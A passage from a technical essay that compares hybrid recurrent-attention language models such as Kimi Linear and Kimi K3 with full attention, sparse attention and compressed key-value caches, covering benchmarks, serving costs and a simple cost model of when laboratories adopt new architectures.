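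Kimi Linear's lead on long texts depended on removing the position signals from its full-attention layers. When Zhang and colleagues left them in, the same hybrid averaged 51.8, slightly less than full attention. The choice of recurrent layer also mattered, since the Gated DeltaNet hybrid did better than full attention on most short tests but worse on long texts.

In smaller experiments, they varied the ratio and measured perplexity on held-out text:

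| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (full attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

With three KDA layers per attention layer, the loss was 0.021 nats lower than with full attention. An equal split did almost as well but needs twice as many attention layers, so the model takes more resources to run.

To put a compute multiplier on the gain, Zhang and colleagues trained both designs at five sizes, with 0.65 to 1.7 billion parameters in use per token. With $C$ for training compute in petaflop/s-days (the work of a machine doing $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day), they fitted

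$$L_{\text{full}}=2.3092\,C^{-0.0536},\qquad L_{\text{Kimi Linear}}=2.2879\,C^{-0.0527}$$

Zhang and colleagues report a multiplier of about 1.16. As in MiniMax's fits, the hybrid's loss falls slightly more slowly than full attention's as compute grows, so the multiplier shrinks by about 4% with every tenfold increase in compute. If the curves held, Kimi Linear's advantage would disappear at 10,000 times the compute of the largest run. But a change of 0.001 in one exponent would reverse that forecast, and fits to five small models can't determine the exponents that precisely. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to Kimi Linear, because they tuned the training settings for full attention and reused them for the hybrid.

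The Kimi Linear paper also covers reinforcement learning, the stage that had worried MiniMax. With the same algorithm and settings, Kimi Linear improved faster than the full-attention model on the mathematics training problems, and it scored higher on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 throughout training. This is evidence that hybrids don't have to lose ground during post-training, as Olmo Hybrid had.

Kimi Linear's cache was up to 75% smaller than the full-attention model's, as expected when a quarter of the layers use attention. At a million tokens, Kimi Linear took 1.84 milliseconds to generate each token and the full-attention model took 11.48, a speedup of about six. Much of that speedup came from the memory saving, which let the hybrid process more texts at once. With a single text, Kimi Linear was only 2.2 times as fast. It processed a million-token prompt 2.9 times as fast as the full-attention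 model, but was no faster on prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026, has 58 times as many parameters as the trial model. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls it essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. Of its 93 layers, 69 use KDA and 24 use full attention in MLA form. A group of three KDA layers and one attention layer repeats 23 times, followed by one more attention layer.

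This design suits a model with a million-token context window because it needs much less cache memory. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), the 24 attention layers together store about 27 KB per token, or roughly 27 GB for a million tokens. With MLA in all 93 layers, the cache would need about 105 GB. When the model is divided among eight GPUs in the usual way, each GPU has to hold a full copy of the attention cache. The KDA layers add only about 54 MB per GPU.

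At release, Moonshot reported that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the time, but beat every other model it tested, open and closed. It acknowledged that the gap to those two was noticeable in use. A model in which three quarters of the layers are recurrent could therefore come close to the closed leaders.

On BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure facts on the web, K3 scored 90.4 when it kept its whole history in the million-token context window and 91.2 when the software condensed the history after 300,000 tokens. K3 could evidently work with a very long history, but a condensed one worked just as well on this task.

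Moonshot also reported that K3 used training compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, Kimi K2, which had full attention. That gain reflects KDA as well as better data, a new training recipe, more selective use of the model's parameters, and Attention Residuals, which let each layer choose among the outputs of earlier layers instead of adding them all up. Moonshot separately estimated that Attention Residuals improved efficiency by a factor of 1.25, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Multiplying that by the 1.16 from the Kimi Linear trial gives 1.45, which would leave a factor of about 1.7 for the other changes. Gains measured separately in small models may not multiply this way, but KDA probably accounts for a fairly small share of the total.

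### Prefix caching for a recurrent state

vLLM and Moonshot redesigned the core of vLLM's cache management for K3. vLLM (2026) described prefix caching as the hardest part of supporting the model. Zhang and colleagues had presented Kimi Linear as compatible with existing serving software, with no changes to caching, which proved too optimistic at K3's scale.

As with any recurrent layer, the server can continue only from a point where it saved the state. In K3, one copy of the state takes as much memory on each GPU as the attention cache for about 2,000 tokens. Saving a copy at every token of a million-token text would take 54 TB per GPU.

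The solution is to save only some of the states. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes three rules:

- Save the state at regular intervals, for example every 32,000 tokens.
- Save it at the end of each prompt, because the next turn of a conversation usually begins by repeating everything up to there.
- Save it at the end of any other shared passage when that passage turns up a second time.

Suppose a conversation has a 50,000-token prompt, and the server saves the state at tokens 32,000 and 50,000. The next turn can start from token 50,000. Another request might share only the first 40,000 tokens, perhaps because it uses the same program files. The server then restores the state from token 32,000 and reprocesses the next 8,000 tokens. Since this passage has now appeared twice, the server also saves the state at token 40,000, so a third request that shares those 40,000 tokens can start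 there.

For a million-token text, saving the recurrent layers' state every 32,000 tokens takes about 1.7 GB per GPU, while the attention cache takes 27 GB. In practice, therefore, the recurrent layers' memory grows with the length of the text, as SemiAnalysis points out, but it grows slowly.

vLLM also had to change how it matches prefixes. It stores caches in blocks, and because KDA states are so large, a block had to cover several thousand tokens. A reusable prefix could end only where a block ended, so two requests that shared nearly all of a prompt might still reuse none of it. The new version can find a match inside a block. It copies the saved state before continuing from it, so the original stays intact for other requests.

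Prefix caching makes a large difference to what Kimi's customers pay. The company charges $0.30 per million cached input tokens and $3.00 per million for the rest, and it reports that more than 90% of input tokens in coding work come from the cache. At exactly 90%, the average price is $0.57 per million. Without prefix caching, it would be $3.00, more than five times as much. For long coding sessions, a hybrid without prefix caching could easily have cost more to use than a transformer with it.

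Speculative decoding, another of MiniMax's complaints, raised the same problem. Saving the state after every guess takes 64 KB per head, so SGLang instead saves the roughly 1 KB of inputs that each guess would add to the state. It then applies the inputs from the accepted guesses to the last confirmed state. LMSYS reports that this needs about 1/32 of the memory. With speculative decoding, SGLang's speed for a single user rose from about 113 to 423 tokens a second, and vLLM's rose from 118 to 370.

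When MiniMax gave up its hybrid, Sun thought such problems looked solvable. Nine months later, Moonshot, Nvidia, AMD and the developers of two serving programs had together largely solved them. vLLM's new caching code also works for other hybrids with linear layers, so the next laboratory to adopt one will have less to build.

### Kernels written by an early K3

A new kind of layer also needs new kernels, the small programs that carry out its operations on a GPU. Moonshot wrote and released a set for KDA called FlashKDA. An outside programmer, Shikhar Mishra, made it faster on an older Nvidia chip, and vLLM's developers tested and adopted the improvements within a day.

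Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in the model's development. Moonshot also gave several models up to 24 hours each to speed up four kernel tasks, which covered KDA, Attention Residuals and MLA on chips from Nvidia and another maker. K3 did about as well as Claude Fable 5 and much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

This could weaken the transformer's advantage as the incumbent, much of which comes from years of hand-optimised code. If a model can produce good kernels for an unfamiliar layer in a day, a new architecture needs fewer specialists to become competitive. But the same models can also speed up transformer kernels, so the gap won't necessarily close. And Moonshot already had working KDA kernels in 2025, well before K3, so this case doesn't show that a model could have written the first ones.

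LMSYS reports that SGLang's first working version of K3 generated 44 tokens a second for a single user, and that optimisations raised this to 113 without changing the model. Judging the design by the first version would have underestimated its speed by a factor of 2.5. Most of the gain came from faster communication between GPUs and less overhead, and only a little from faster KDA kernels.

New kernels also need careful checking. In an early version of SGLang's speculative decoding method, one formula differed slightly from the original. The outputs looked correct, but the recurrent state gradually drifted from its true value.

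### Uptake outside Moonshot

The Russian company Yandex used KDA in an 80-billion-parameter model that it trained from scratch on about 18 trillion tokens and released in November 2026. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports 36 KDA layers and 12 full-attention layers, the same three-to-one ratio as in Kimi Linear. In tests with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 nats and raised scores by 2 to 6 points in mathematics and 5 points on MMLU-Pro. These results independently support Zhang and colleagues' finding that KDA works better than Gated DeltaNet.

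Yandex started from the Qwen3-Next architecture and reports no comparison with a pure transformer, so its results aren't evidence that either layer is better than full attention. Yandex treated the hybrid as the established design that a new layer had to improve on.

Yandex also trained larger models on 2 trillion tokens each, introducing its changes one after another. Better data raised the average score by 4.0 points, from 63.0 to 67.0. The new architecture, which included Attention Residuals as well as KDA, then raised it by another 1.6 points to 68.6, with gains in programming and reasoning but a small loss in mathematics.

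Raschka notes that GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also uses KDA. Moonshot kept all 69 KDA layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in November 2026, but replaced full attention with sparse attention in the other 24 layers.

### What the adopters had before they committed

Nvidia, Alibaba and Moonshot all tested the design in a smaller model first:

| | Nvidia | Alibaba | Moonshot |
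|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 8 billion parameters, 3.5 trillion tokens | Qwen3-Next, 80 billion parameters | Kimi Linear, 48 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Quality against attention alone | Ahead on all 12 standard tests | Better in the company's own experiments | Ahead on most tests, with a compute multiplier of 1.16 |
| Serving gain | Much smaller cache | Over 10 times the throughput of an older, denser model beyond 32,000 tokens | About 6 times faster generation at a million tokens |
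| Kernels | Its own | Public linear-attention code available | Its own |

None of the three had to give up average quality for speed. The quality gains were modest, but the faster model was at least as good on most tests. Moonshot and Nvidia could also write their own GPU code, so they didn't depend on others to make the new layers fast.

MiniMax also had a successful trial, large expected savings and its own kernels when it built MiniMax-Text-01, but it still went back to full attention. One difference is that MiniMax used an older linear layer. Another is that Moonshot compared its hybrid with full attention on long texts and in reinforcement learning before it built the large model, whereas MiniMax discovered its hybrid's weakness only at larger scale.

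## How attention itself became cheaper

The hybrids in the large released models mostly competed against full attention. Meanwhile, other engineers kept reducing the memory and computation that attention needs. A recurrent design could therefore start with a large advantage over attention and lose much of it by the time a laboratory had trained a big model with that design.

### Griffin and RecurrentGemma

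Google DeepMind tried a recurrent design early, presenting two architectures in *Griffin* (De, Smith and colleagues, 2024). Hawk is purely recurrent, while Griffin repeats two recurrent layers and one sliding-window attention layer (RRW), with a window of 1,024 tokens. Neither uses full attention, so their memory use stops growing once the text is longer than the window.

De and colleagues also trained a transformer on the same data and gave all three designs the same tuning budget. The table also includes Llama 2, Meta's open transformer.

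| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | Average of six short tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 6 billion parameters | 300 billion | 38.9 | 64.2 |
| Hawk, 7 billion | 300 billion | 35.0 | 63.8 |
| Griffin, 7 billion | 300 billion | 39.3 | 65.8 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 2 trillion | 45.3 | 65.3 |
| Griffin, 14 billion | 300 billion | 49.5 | 69.5 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 2 trillion | 54.8 | 69.3 |

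Griffin matched Llama 2's average with about a seventh of the training tokens, but trailed it by more than five points on MMLU. The two families were also trained on different data, so the smaller Griffin's 1.6-point lead over the first model in the table is better evidence. Griffin also had the usual recall problem. It looked up phone numbers perfectly until the phone book exceeded its window, then got worse, while the transformer was almost perfect up to the length of its training texts.

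Google then released two open models based on Griffin. According to *RecurrentGemma* (2024), both were trained on 2 trillion tokens, while the corresponding Gemma transformers were trained on 3 trillion and 6 trillion tokens of the same kind of data. Across 18 short tests, the smaller recurrent model averaged 44.6 against Gemma's 45.0, and the larger one averaged 56.1 against 56.9.

The larger model also generated text up to about 100 times as fast as Gemma 7B. *RecurrentGemma* attributes this mainly to Gemma 7B's use of multi-head attention, in which every head stores its own keys and values. The smaller Gemma already shared one set among all its heads. Google could therefore have removed much of the speed gap by doing the same in Gemma 7B, without adding any recurrent layers.

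Later Gemma models combine sliding-window and full attention and have no recurrent layers. Griffin's design didn't become the standard for the family, even though it reached near-parity on short tests with fewer training tokens. That decision came later, so the reasons for it aren't in either paper.

### Memory traffic and cache size

FlashAttention, from 2022, reduces memory traffic. A straightforward attention program writes the score for every pair of tokens to the GPU's main memory and then reads the scores back to apply softmax. For a text of 32,768 tokens, that is about a billion scores per head, or 2 GiB at two bytes each. FlashAttention instead works through the keys and values in blocks and keeps two running totals for each query in the GPU's fast memory:

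$$\ell=\sum_i e^{s_i-m},\qquad u=\sum_i e^{s_i-m}\,v_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $m$ is the largest score so far. If a new block contains a larger score, the program rescales both totals. The output $u/\ell$ matches that of ordinary attention apart from rounding. The arithmetic still grows with $n^2$ and the KV cache stays the same size, but the hardware spends much less time moving data. Mamba's code uses a similar idea, and Tri Dao worked on both.

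Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, shrinks the cache further than grouped-query attention does. It stores one compressed list of numbers per token, from which every head can compute its own keys and values. *KV-LTM* (2026) gives the memory per token as

$$\text{grouped-query: } 2LHdb,\qquad \text{latent: } L(d_c+d_R)\,b$$

for $L$ layers, $H$ shared sets of keys and values, $d$ numbers per key and $b$ bytes per number. DeepSeek's compressed list has $d_c=512$ numbers, plus $d_R=64$ for the token's position. At two bytes per number, a latent layer needs 1,152 bytes per token, compared with 4,096 for a grouped-query layer with eight sets of 128-number keys and values.

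*GLM-5* (2026) notes that the smaller cache requires more computation during generation, because each head's dot product covers 576 numbers instead of 128. Z.ai, the Chinese company that built GLM-5, also found at first that latent attention gave worse models than grouped-query attention, by 4.4 points on BBH and 5.0 on a programming test. Adjusting the optimiser to treat each head's weights separately cut these gaps to 1.5 and 1.8 points. So a training recipe that suits one kind of attention can make a similar kind look worse than it is.

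Sliding windows limit both the computation and the cache, but most models pair them with layers that can reach older text.

### How DeepSeek's sparse attention works

Sparse attention reduces computation without fixing in advance which tokens a layer can attend to. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a version that processes each new token in three steps.

A small scorer, which DeepSeek calls the lightning indexer, first rates every earlier token $s$ for the current token $t$:

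$$I_{t,s}=\sum_j w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(q^I_{t,j}\cdot k^I_s\big)$$

The scorer has its own small queries $q^I$ and keys $k^I$. ReLU sets negative matches to zero, and the weights $w$ set how much each of the scorer's heads counts. The layer then keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs ordinary softmax attention on only those tokens.

Suppose full attention would give five earlier tokens weights of 2%, 70%, 1%, 25% and 2%, and the layer may keep only two. If the scorer picks the second and fourth, their weights become about 74% and 26%, and the output hardly changes. If it picks the second and fifth, the layer loses the fourth token, which should have had a quarter of the weight. The method therefore depends on how well the scorer can predict which tokens full attention would weight most, using much less compute.

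Starting from its finished model V3.1, DeepSeek first trained only the scorer, using 2.1 billion tokens to teach it to reproduce the attention weights summed over all heads. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens.

At 131,072 tokens, the layer attends to one token in 64. The total saving is much less than 64-fold because, as in MiniMax M3, the scorer still has to rate every token. The scorer has few heads and works at low precision, so each rating takes little computation, but the total still grows with $n^2$. *GLM-5* reports that attention computation falls by a factor of 1.5 to 2 overall for long texts, while the cache stays the same size.

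Users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, rated the sparse model and V3.1 about equally, and the sparse model scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long documents. Because the sparse model had also trained for longer, these results are evidence that the selection did little harm, but they don't show that it helped.

### Z.ai's comparison of cheaper layers

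Z.ai tested several alternatives to full attention before building GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model. It replaced half of the full-attention layers in a 9-billion-parameter transformer with each alternative, then trained each version on another 190 billion tokens. The table gives their scores at a context length of 128,000 tokens.

| Layers replacing half of the attention | RULER | Similar passages in a conversation (MRCR) | Learning from examples (HELMET) | Finding code (RepoQA) |
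|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 35.4 | 77.4 | 65.8 |
| Sliding windows, alternating | 44.9 | 28.8 | 63.5 | 39.3 |
| Sliding windows, placed by a search | 69.6 | 33.6 | 74.6 | 51.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 64.0 | 30.2 | 74.8 | 56.2 |
| Simplified Gated DeltaNet | 67.0 | 31.3 | 81.8 | 58.5 |

The simplified version of Gated DeltaNet has no gates and reuses the attention layer's weights. It beat the original transformer at learning from examples, but every replacement scored lower than the transformer on the three retrieval tests. The choice of layers to replace mattered about as much as the choice of replacement. Before any further training, the arrangement of windows found by search scored 54.0 on RULER, compared with 6.5 for the alternating arrangement.

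Z.ai tried DeepSeek's sparse attention on another model, GLM-4.7-Flash. Training only the scorer lowered the RULER score at 128,000 tokens from 79.2 to 71.4. Training the whole model on 150 billion tokens reduced the drop to 0.35 points. This looks far better than anything in the table, but the base model and the amount of training were different. The test also measures how well a finished transformer adapts, which favors the method closest to what the transformer already does.

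Adapting GLM-5 to sparse attention took only 20 billion of its 28.5 trillion training tokens. At a context length of 128,000 tokens, its score on a reading test rose from 79.7 to 86.0, while its score on HotpotQA fell from 66.3 to 63.0. The GLM-5 report calls sparse attention "lossless by construction", which is too strong, because a layer can't use a token that its scorer has missed. Nvidia's hybrid also trailed its transformer on HotpotQA, a multi-hop test, so sparse attention may have a milder form of the same weakness.

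### DeepSeek-V4 compresses the cache too

V3.2 left the cache at full size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that alternates between two kinds of layer, both of which also shrink the cache. One blends every four tokens into a single cache entry and runs the scorer on these entries. The other blends every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries, about 7,800 for a text of a million tokens. Both kinds keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed.

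At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache, although it uses more parameters per token. DeepSeek puts the cache at about 2% of what a common form of grouped-query attention would need. V4-Pro's base model scored 51.5 on LongBench v2, against 40.2 for V3.2. The smaller V4-Flash scored 44.7 with about a third of V3.2's active parameters, though it did worse on two tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also changed the data and the optimiser, so the differences in score can't be attributed to the new attention alone, but the scores make a serious loss of long-text ability unlikely.

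*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports shrinking the cache further by sharing one cache across several layers and storing most cached numbers in four bits. The table shows how much DeepSeek has shrunk its cache in less than three years. The first figure follows from DeepSeek's statement that its newest cache is 437 times smaller per token, and the second comes from *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026).

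| DeepSeek model | Main change | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Grouped-query attention | About 389,000 bytes |
| V2 | Latent attention | 69,120 bytes |
| V4-Flash | Several tokens per entry | About 3,600 bytes |
| V4.1-Flash | Sharing between layers, four-bit numbers | 890 bytes |

The last two figures leave out the sliding windows, whose memory doesn't grow with the text. A cache 50 times smaller than DeepSeek's in 2023 would be smaller than V2's but larger than V4's. The scorers are also starting to need less compute. According to a model card cited in *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), GLM-5.2 uses one scorer for every four sparse layers.

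### Is a recurrent layer better than a window?

If full or sparse attention handles long-range dependencies in a hybrid, the other layers may not need a recurrent state. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, using small models in which half the layers used full attention. The other half used either sliding-window attention, with windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, or a recurrent layer (lightning attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet).

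All the designs had nearly the same average loss. On tokens that depend on distant text, they differed widely early in training, but the differences shrank as training continued. Qiao and colleagues then limited how far back each kind of layer could reach in trained models. Limiting the recurrent layers to about 2,000 tokens barely changed the predictions, but the same limit on the full-attention layers made the predictions much worse. The recurrent states evidently carried little information from far back.

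The model with the largest window was the slowest to learn long-distance retrieval. Qiao and colleagues suggest that a 2,048-token window already contains most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so the full-attention layers get little training in retrieving information from further back. A 128-token window forces them to learn this sooner.

They also removed the position signals from the full-attention layers of the 128-token hybrid. This raised the 0.66-billion-parameter model's RULER score at 16,000 tokens from 46.1 to 52.9, while a transformer with full attention throughout scored 47.2. Kimi Linear beat full attention on long texts only with the same change. Part of its lead may therefore have come from removing the position signals, which can also be done in a model without recurrent layers.

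Other evidence favors recurrent layers. Amazon's converted hybrids did better on long texts with recurrent layers than with 512-token windows, and MiniMax's early experiments found a very large gap in the same direction. Z.ai's results are mixed, since well-placed windows beat both types of recurrent layer on RULER but did worse at finding code. Qiao and colleagues' results may differ because of the amount of training and the share of full attention. They trained small models for a long time relative to their size and kept full attention in half the layers, whereas many large hybrids keep it in a quarter or less. They also didn't test Kimi Delta Attention. Their result is a good reason to include a small-window hybrid in any comparison, but it doesn't establish that recurrent layers are useless in a model like Kimi K3.

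### How much of the saving remains

Because generation time depends mostly on reading the weights and the cache from memory, De and colleagues approximate the time per step as

$$\text{time}\approx\frac{\text{weights}+\text{batch size}\times\text{cache per text}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}$$

Suppose a server reads 16 GB of weights and handles 100 texts with a 1 GB cache each. A recurrent design that removes the cache entirely would cut the data read from 116 GB to 16 GB, making generation 7.3 times as fast. If better attention has already shrunk each cache to 0.1 GB, the server reads 26 GB, and the same design makes generation only 1.6 times as fast.

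Kimi K3 allows a more realistic estimate of the memory that recurrent layers save. According to *NVFP4-MLA* (2026), the cache for the model's 24 attention layers takes 9,072 bytes per token at about four bits per number, or 9.1 GB for a million tokens. If all 93 layers used latent attention, the cache would take about 35 GB, so the recurrent layers save 26 GB.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 40 layers and needs 890 bytes of cache per token. If its cache grew in proportion to depth, a 93-layer version would need about 2.1 GB for a million tokens. Replacing the same 69 layers with recurrent ones would then save about 1.5 GB, or 6% of the original 26 GB. The copies of the recurrent state that K3's servers keep for prefix caching take about 1.7 GB per GPU at this length, which could cancel out that saving. This estimate assumes that DeepSeek's compression would work as well in a model of K3's size,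 which is uncertain.

The computation left to save is also small. V4.1-Flash needs only a quarter more computation per generated token with a million tokens of context than with 4,000, so a recurrent layer that needed none for the extra text could save at most a fifth of the total. Kimi Linear, by contrast, had cut generation time at a million tokens by 84% compared with full attention.

V3.2 and MiniMax M3 both keep an entry for every token in every layer, so a hybrid still has its full memory advantage over them. Only combining selection with compression removes most of the hybrid's savings in both memory and computation.

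The calculated saving in cache size can depend greatly on the model used for comparison. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) calculates, partly from assumed dimensions, that K3's cache is about 107 times smaller than that of a dense model with the same depth and width. The dense model's cache size in this calculation corresponds to storing separate keys and values for every head, which K3's attention layers don't do. Compared with a model that uses latent attention in every layer, K3's cache would be 3.9 times smaller.

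### More effort or a better answer

Attention progressed partly because nearly every laboratory already had transformers. An improvement to attention was useful to all of them at once, so it attracted more engineers than any single recurrent layer could. Z.ai could add sparse attention to a nearly finished model with less than 0.1% of its training tokens. A company in that position has no comparable way to add recurrent layers, as the losses in Z.ai's own conversions show. Recurrent layers might also have improved faster with the same effort.

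But DeepSeek's later choices are hard to explain by convenience, because they took so much new engineering that the company could have built a recurrent hybrid instead. V4 needed new GPU programs and new cache management. Storing its sliding-window entries for every token would take about eight times as much space as the compressed cache, so one of DeepSeek's solutions is to save them at intervals and recompute the rest, much as K3's servers do with recurrent states. V4.1-Flash also used sparse attention throughout training, so DeepSeek wasn't merely reusing an old model.

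Sparse attention also has the technical advantage of postponing the choice of what to remember. Pure recurrent models recall worst when the question comes last, whereas a sparse layer keeps an entry for each token or small group of tokens and selects among them once the query arrives. V4 loses some of this benefit by blending tokens, but it still keeps separate entries for different parts of the text.

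More efficient attention has also helped the hybrids. K3 uses latent attention, and four-bit storage shrinks its cache by about two thirds. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, combines recurrent layers with sparse attention, and Yandex chose a recurrent hybrid as late as November 2026. Now that attention needs less memory, saving memory is a weaker reason to use recurrent layers. Their future probably depends more on whether they also make models better, as the trials by Ai2 and Moonshot suggest they do.

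## How large an advantage was enough

The leading public models have all been transformers since the transformer displaced the LSTM, but several laboratories have replaced most of the attention layers in their models. Some did so for a small measured gain in quality. Moonshot built Kimi K3 after a trial that showed a compute multiplier of 1.16 and much faster generation on long texts. MiniMax and IBM also expected large savings from their hybrids, and both went back to ordinary transformers. So the size of the advantage can't fully explain these decisions. A laboratory also has to judge how likely the advantage is to hold in the full-size model, and how serious a failure would be.

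### The cases side by side

In the table, M marks a result measured against a similarly trained model, estimated from historical data, or calculated from published dimensions. C marks a developer's claim that came without figures or that rests on a comparison between models that also differed in other ways. The first row compares the transformer with the LSTM, and each of the other rows compares a design with a transformer.

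| Case | Quality | Compute multiplier | Serving gain | Scale of the trial | Software to rebuild | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.7 BLEU above GNMT (C), 0.6 below a retuned LSTM with attention (M) | 7.2 (M), or about 2 in GPU time against the retuned LSTM (M) | None, slower at writing translations (C) | 213 million parameters | Little | Replaced the LSTM |
| Pure Mamba-2 | +1.5 on standard tests, −25.5 on RULER (M) | Unknown | Cache 146 times smaller at 32,768 tokens (M) | 8 billion parameters, 3.5 trillion tokens | Kernels, prefix caching | Used mainly in hybrids |
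| RWKV-7 | Level with the best models of its size in English (C) | Unknown | Unknown | 2.9 billion parameters, 5.6 trillion tokens | Kernels, prefix caching | No leading model |
| Griffin | +1.6 on short tests (M) | Unknown | Up to 100 times Gemma 7B's speed (C) | 7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | Kernels | Two small open models, then dropped |
| Nvidia's hybrid | +2.6 on standard tests, +4.4 on RULER (M) | Unknown | 3.3 times the throughput of a similar-sized transformer (C) | 8 billion parameters, 3.5 trillion tokens | Kernels, prefix caching | Adopted in Nemotron |
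| IBM's Granite 4.0 | Unknown | Unknown | Over 70% less memory (C) | Unknown | Customers' serving software | Adopted, then dropped |
| MiniMax's lightning hybrid | Ahead on six of eight tests (M), later a deficit in multi-hop reasoning (C) | Above 1 in small runs (M) | A quarter of DeepSeek-R1's compute at 100,000 tokens (C) | 28 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Kernels, prefix caching, speculative decoding | Adopted, then dropped |
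| Qwen3.5 | Better than attention alone (C) | Unknown | 3.5 times an older model's speed at 32,000 tokens (C) | 80 billion parameters | Prefix caching | Adopted |
| Olmo Hybrid | +4.5 on MMLU-Pro, −13.4 on AIME 2024 after post-training (M) | 1.5 by loss, 2 by MMLU score (M) | At first 1.9 times the GPU time, later 12% less (M) | 7 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens | Numerical fixes in vLLM | Ai2 kept using hybrids |
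| Kimi K3 | +2.3 on long texts (M) | 1.16 (M) | 6 times faster generation at a million tokens (M) | 48 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Kernels, vLLM's cache management, speculative decoding | Adopted |
| MiniMax's sparse attention | Level on MMLU (M) | Unknown | 7.6 times faster generation (M) | 109 billion parameters, 3 trillion tokens | Kernels | Adopted in M3 |

Five of the switches away from full attention have lasted so far: those by Nvidia, Alibaba, Ai2 and Moonshot, and MiniMax's move to sparse attention. In all five designs, some layers can still use softmax attention to reach any earlier part of the text. Each lab had also seen no loss of average quality in a model with at least 7 billion parameters.

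The advantages were very different. Moonshot gained a little training efficiency and a lot of speed. Ai2's hybrid learned much more from each token but at first took more GPU time to run than the transformer. MiniMax's sparse attention was much faster but no better in quality. A gain in either quality or serving could evidently be enough, as long as the other didn't get much worse.

This pattern fits the failures of pure Mamba and Griffin, which have no layers that can look up distant text exactly. It fits the reversals less well, because MiniMax's lightning hybrid and IBM's Granite 4.0 both kept some full attention. An outdated recurrent layer might explain MiniMax's reversal, but it is less likely to explain IBM's, because Nvidia uses similar Mamba layers and has kept them. With eleven cases that differ in so many ways, it's also easy to find a pattern that fits by chance.

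### The cost of a failed run

A hypothetical example shows why a laboratory might reject an architecture that is probably better. The laboratory is about to spend 100 training its next model. The new architecture would save 60 in serving costs if it works, but migrating to it costs 20 whether it works or not. If the finished model is too weak to use, the laboratory has to spend another 100 training a transformer.

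The first 100 doesn't affect the choice, because the laboratory spends it either way. With a chance of success $p$, switching pays on average if

$$60p-20-100(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p>\frac{120}{160}=75\%$$

For a saving $S$, a migration cost $K$ and a cost of failure $F$, the condition is

$$p>\frac{K+F}{S+F}$$

At a 70% chance of success, the laboratory loses 8 on average by switching. To break even, it needs either a 75% chance of success or a saving of about 71 instead of 60.

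A smaller but safer advantage can be worth more than a larger, riskier one. Suppose one design is certain to save 30 units, while another has a 70% chance of saving 60 and otherwise fails. The risky design saves more on average, 42 units against 30. But after subtracting migration and failed runs, the safe design gains 10 units and the risky one loses 8 on average.

The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

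| Situation | Saving | Migration | Cost of failure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 20 | 100 | 75% |
| Software support already exists | 60 | 0 | 100 | 63% |
| The design also has a compute multiplier of 1.16 | 74 | 20 | 100 | 69% |
| Cheaper attention halves the saving | 30 | 20 | 100 | 92% |
| A failure also delays the product, at a cost of 100 | 60 | 20 | 200 | 85% |
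| The failure shows after 8% of training | 60 | 20 | 8 | 41% |
| Conversion of a finished transformer | 60 | 21 | 0 | 35% |

A multiplier of 1.16 saves about 14% of the training compute, which lowers the required chance of success by only six percentage points. Free software lowers it by 12. Catching a failure early, or converting a transformer that the laboratory can fall back on, lowers it far more. The last row assumes that the conversion itself costs 1, which is a high estimate, since Amazon's conversion of Qwen3-32B took less than 0.5% of the original training compute. But converted hybrids have usually performed slightly worse than equally trained transformers. If this reduced the saving to 40, the laboratory would need a 53% chance of success.

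More efficient attention makes it much harder for a new recurrent design to justify replacing the transformer. Even if the recurrent design is still more efficient than a transformer with DeepSeek's compressed key-value cache, the remaining saving may be too small to justify the risk of switching.

### What a cheap trial is worth

Suppose a laboratory gives a design a 60% chance of success. Switching at once would lose 24 on average. A small trial costs 5, always passes a good design and exposes 80% of bad ones. If the laboratory migrates only after a pass, its average result is

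$$0.6\times40-0.08\times120-5=9.4$$

A success is worth 40 after migration, and a failure loses 120. The chance that the design is bad and the trial misses it is 0.08. Switching without a trial loses on average, but a trial makes switching worthwhile if it catches at least 60% of bad designs. If it catches fewer, the laboratory does better to stay with the transformer.

Moonshot's trial model, Kimi Linear, uses 3 billion parameters per token and K3 uses 104 billion, so each training token in the trial took roughly a thirty-fifth as much computation. The trial also covered long texts and reinforcement learning, whereas MiniMax's trial did not reveal the weakness in multi-hop reasoning.

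The example shows why two laboratories with the same average results could reasonably make different choices if one trusted its trial more. It is simplified, because real outcomes aren't just success or failure, and a laboratory can often rescue a disappointing model with more training.

### How seldom changes carry over

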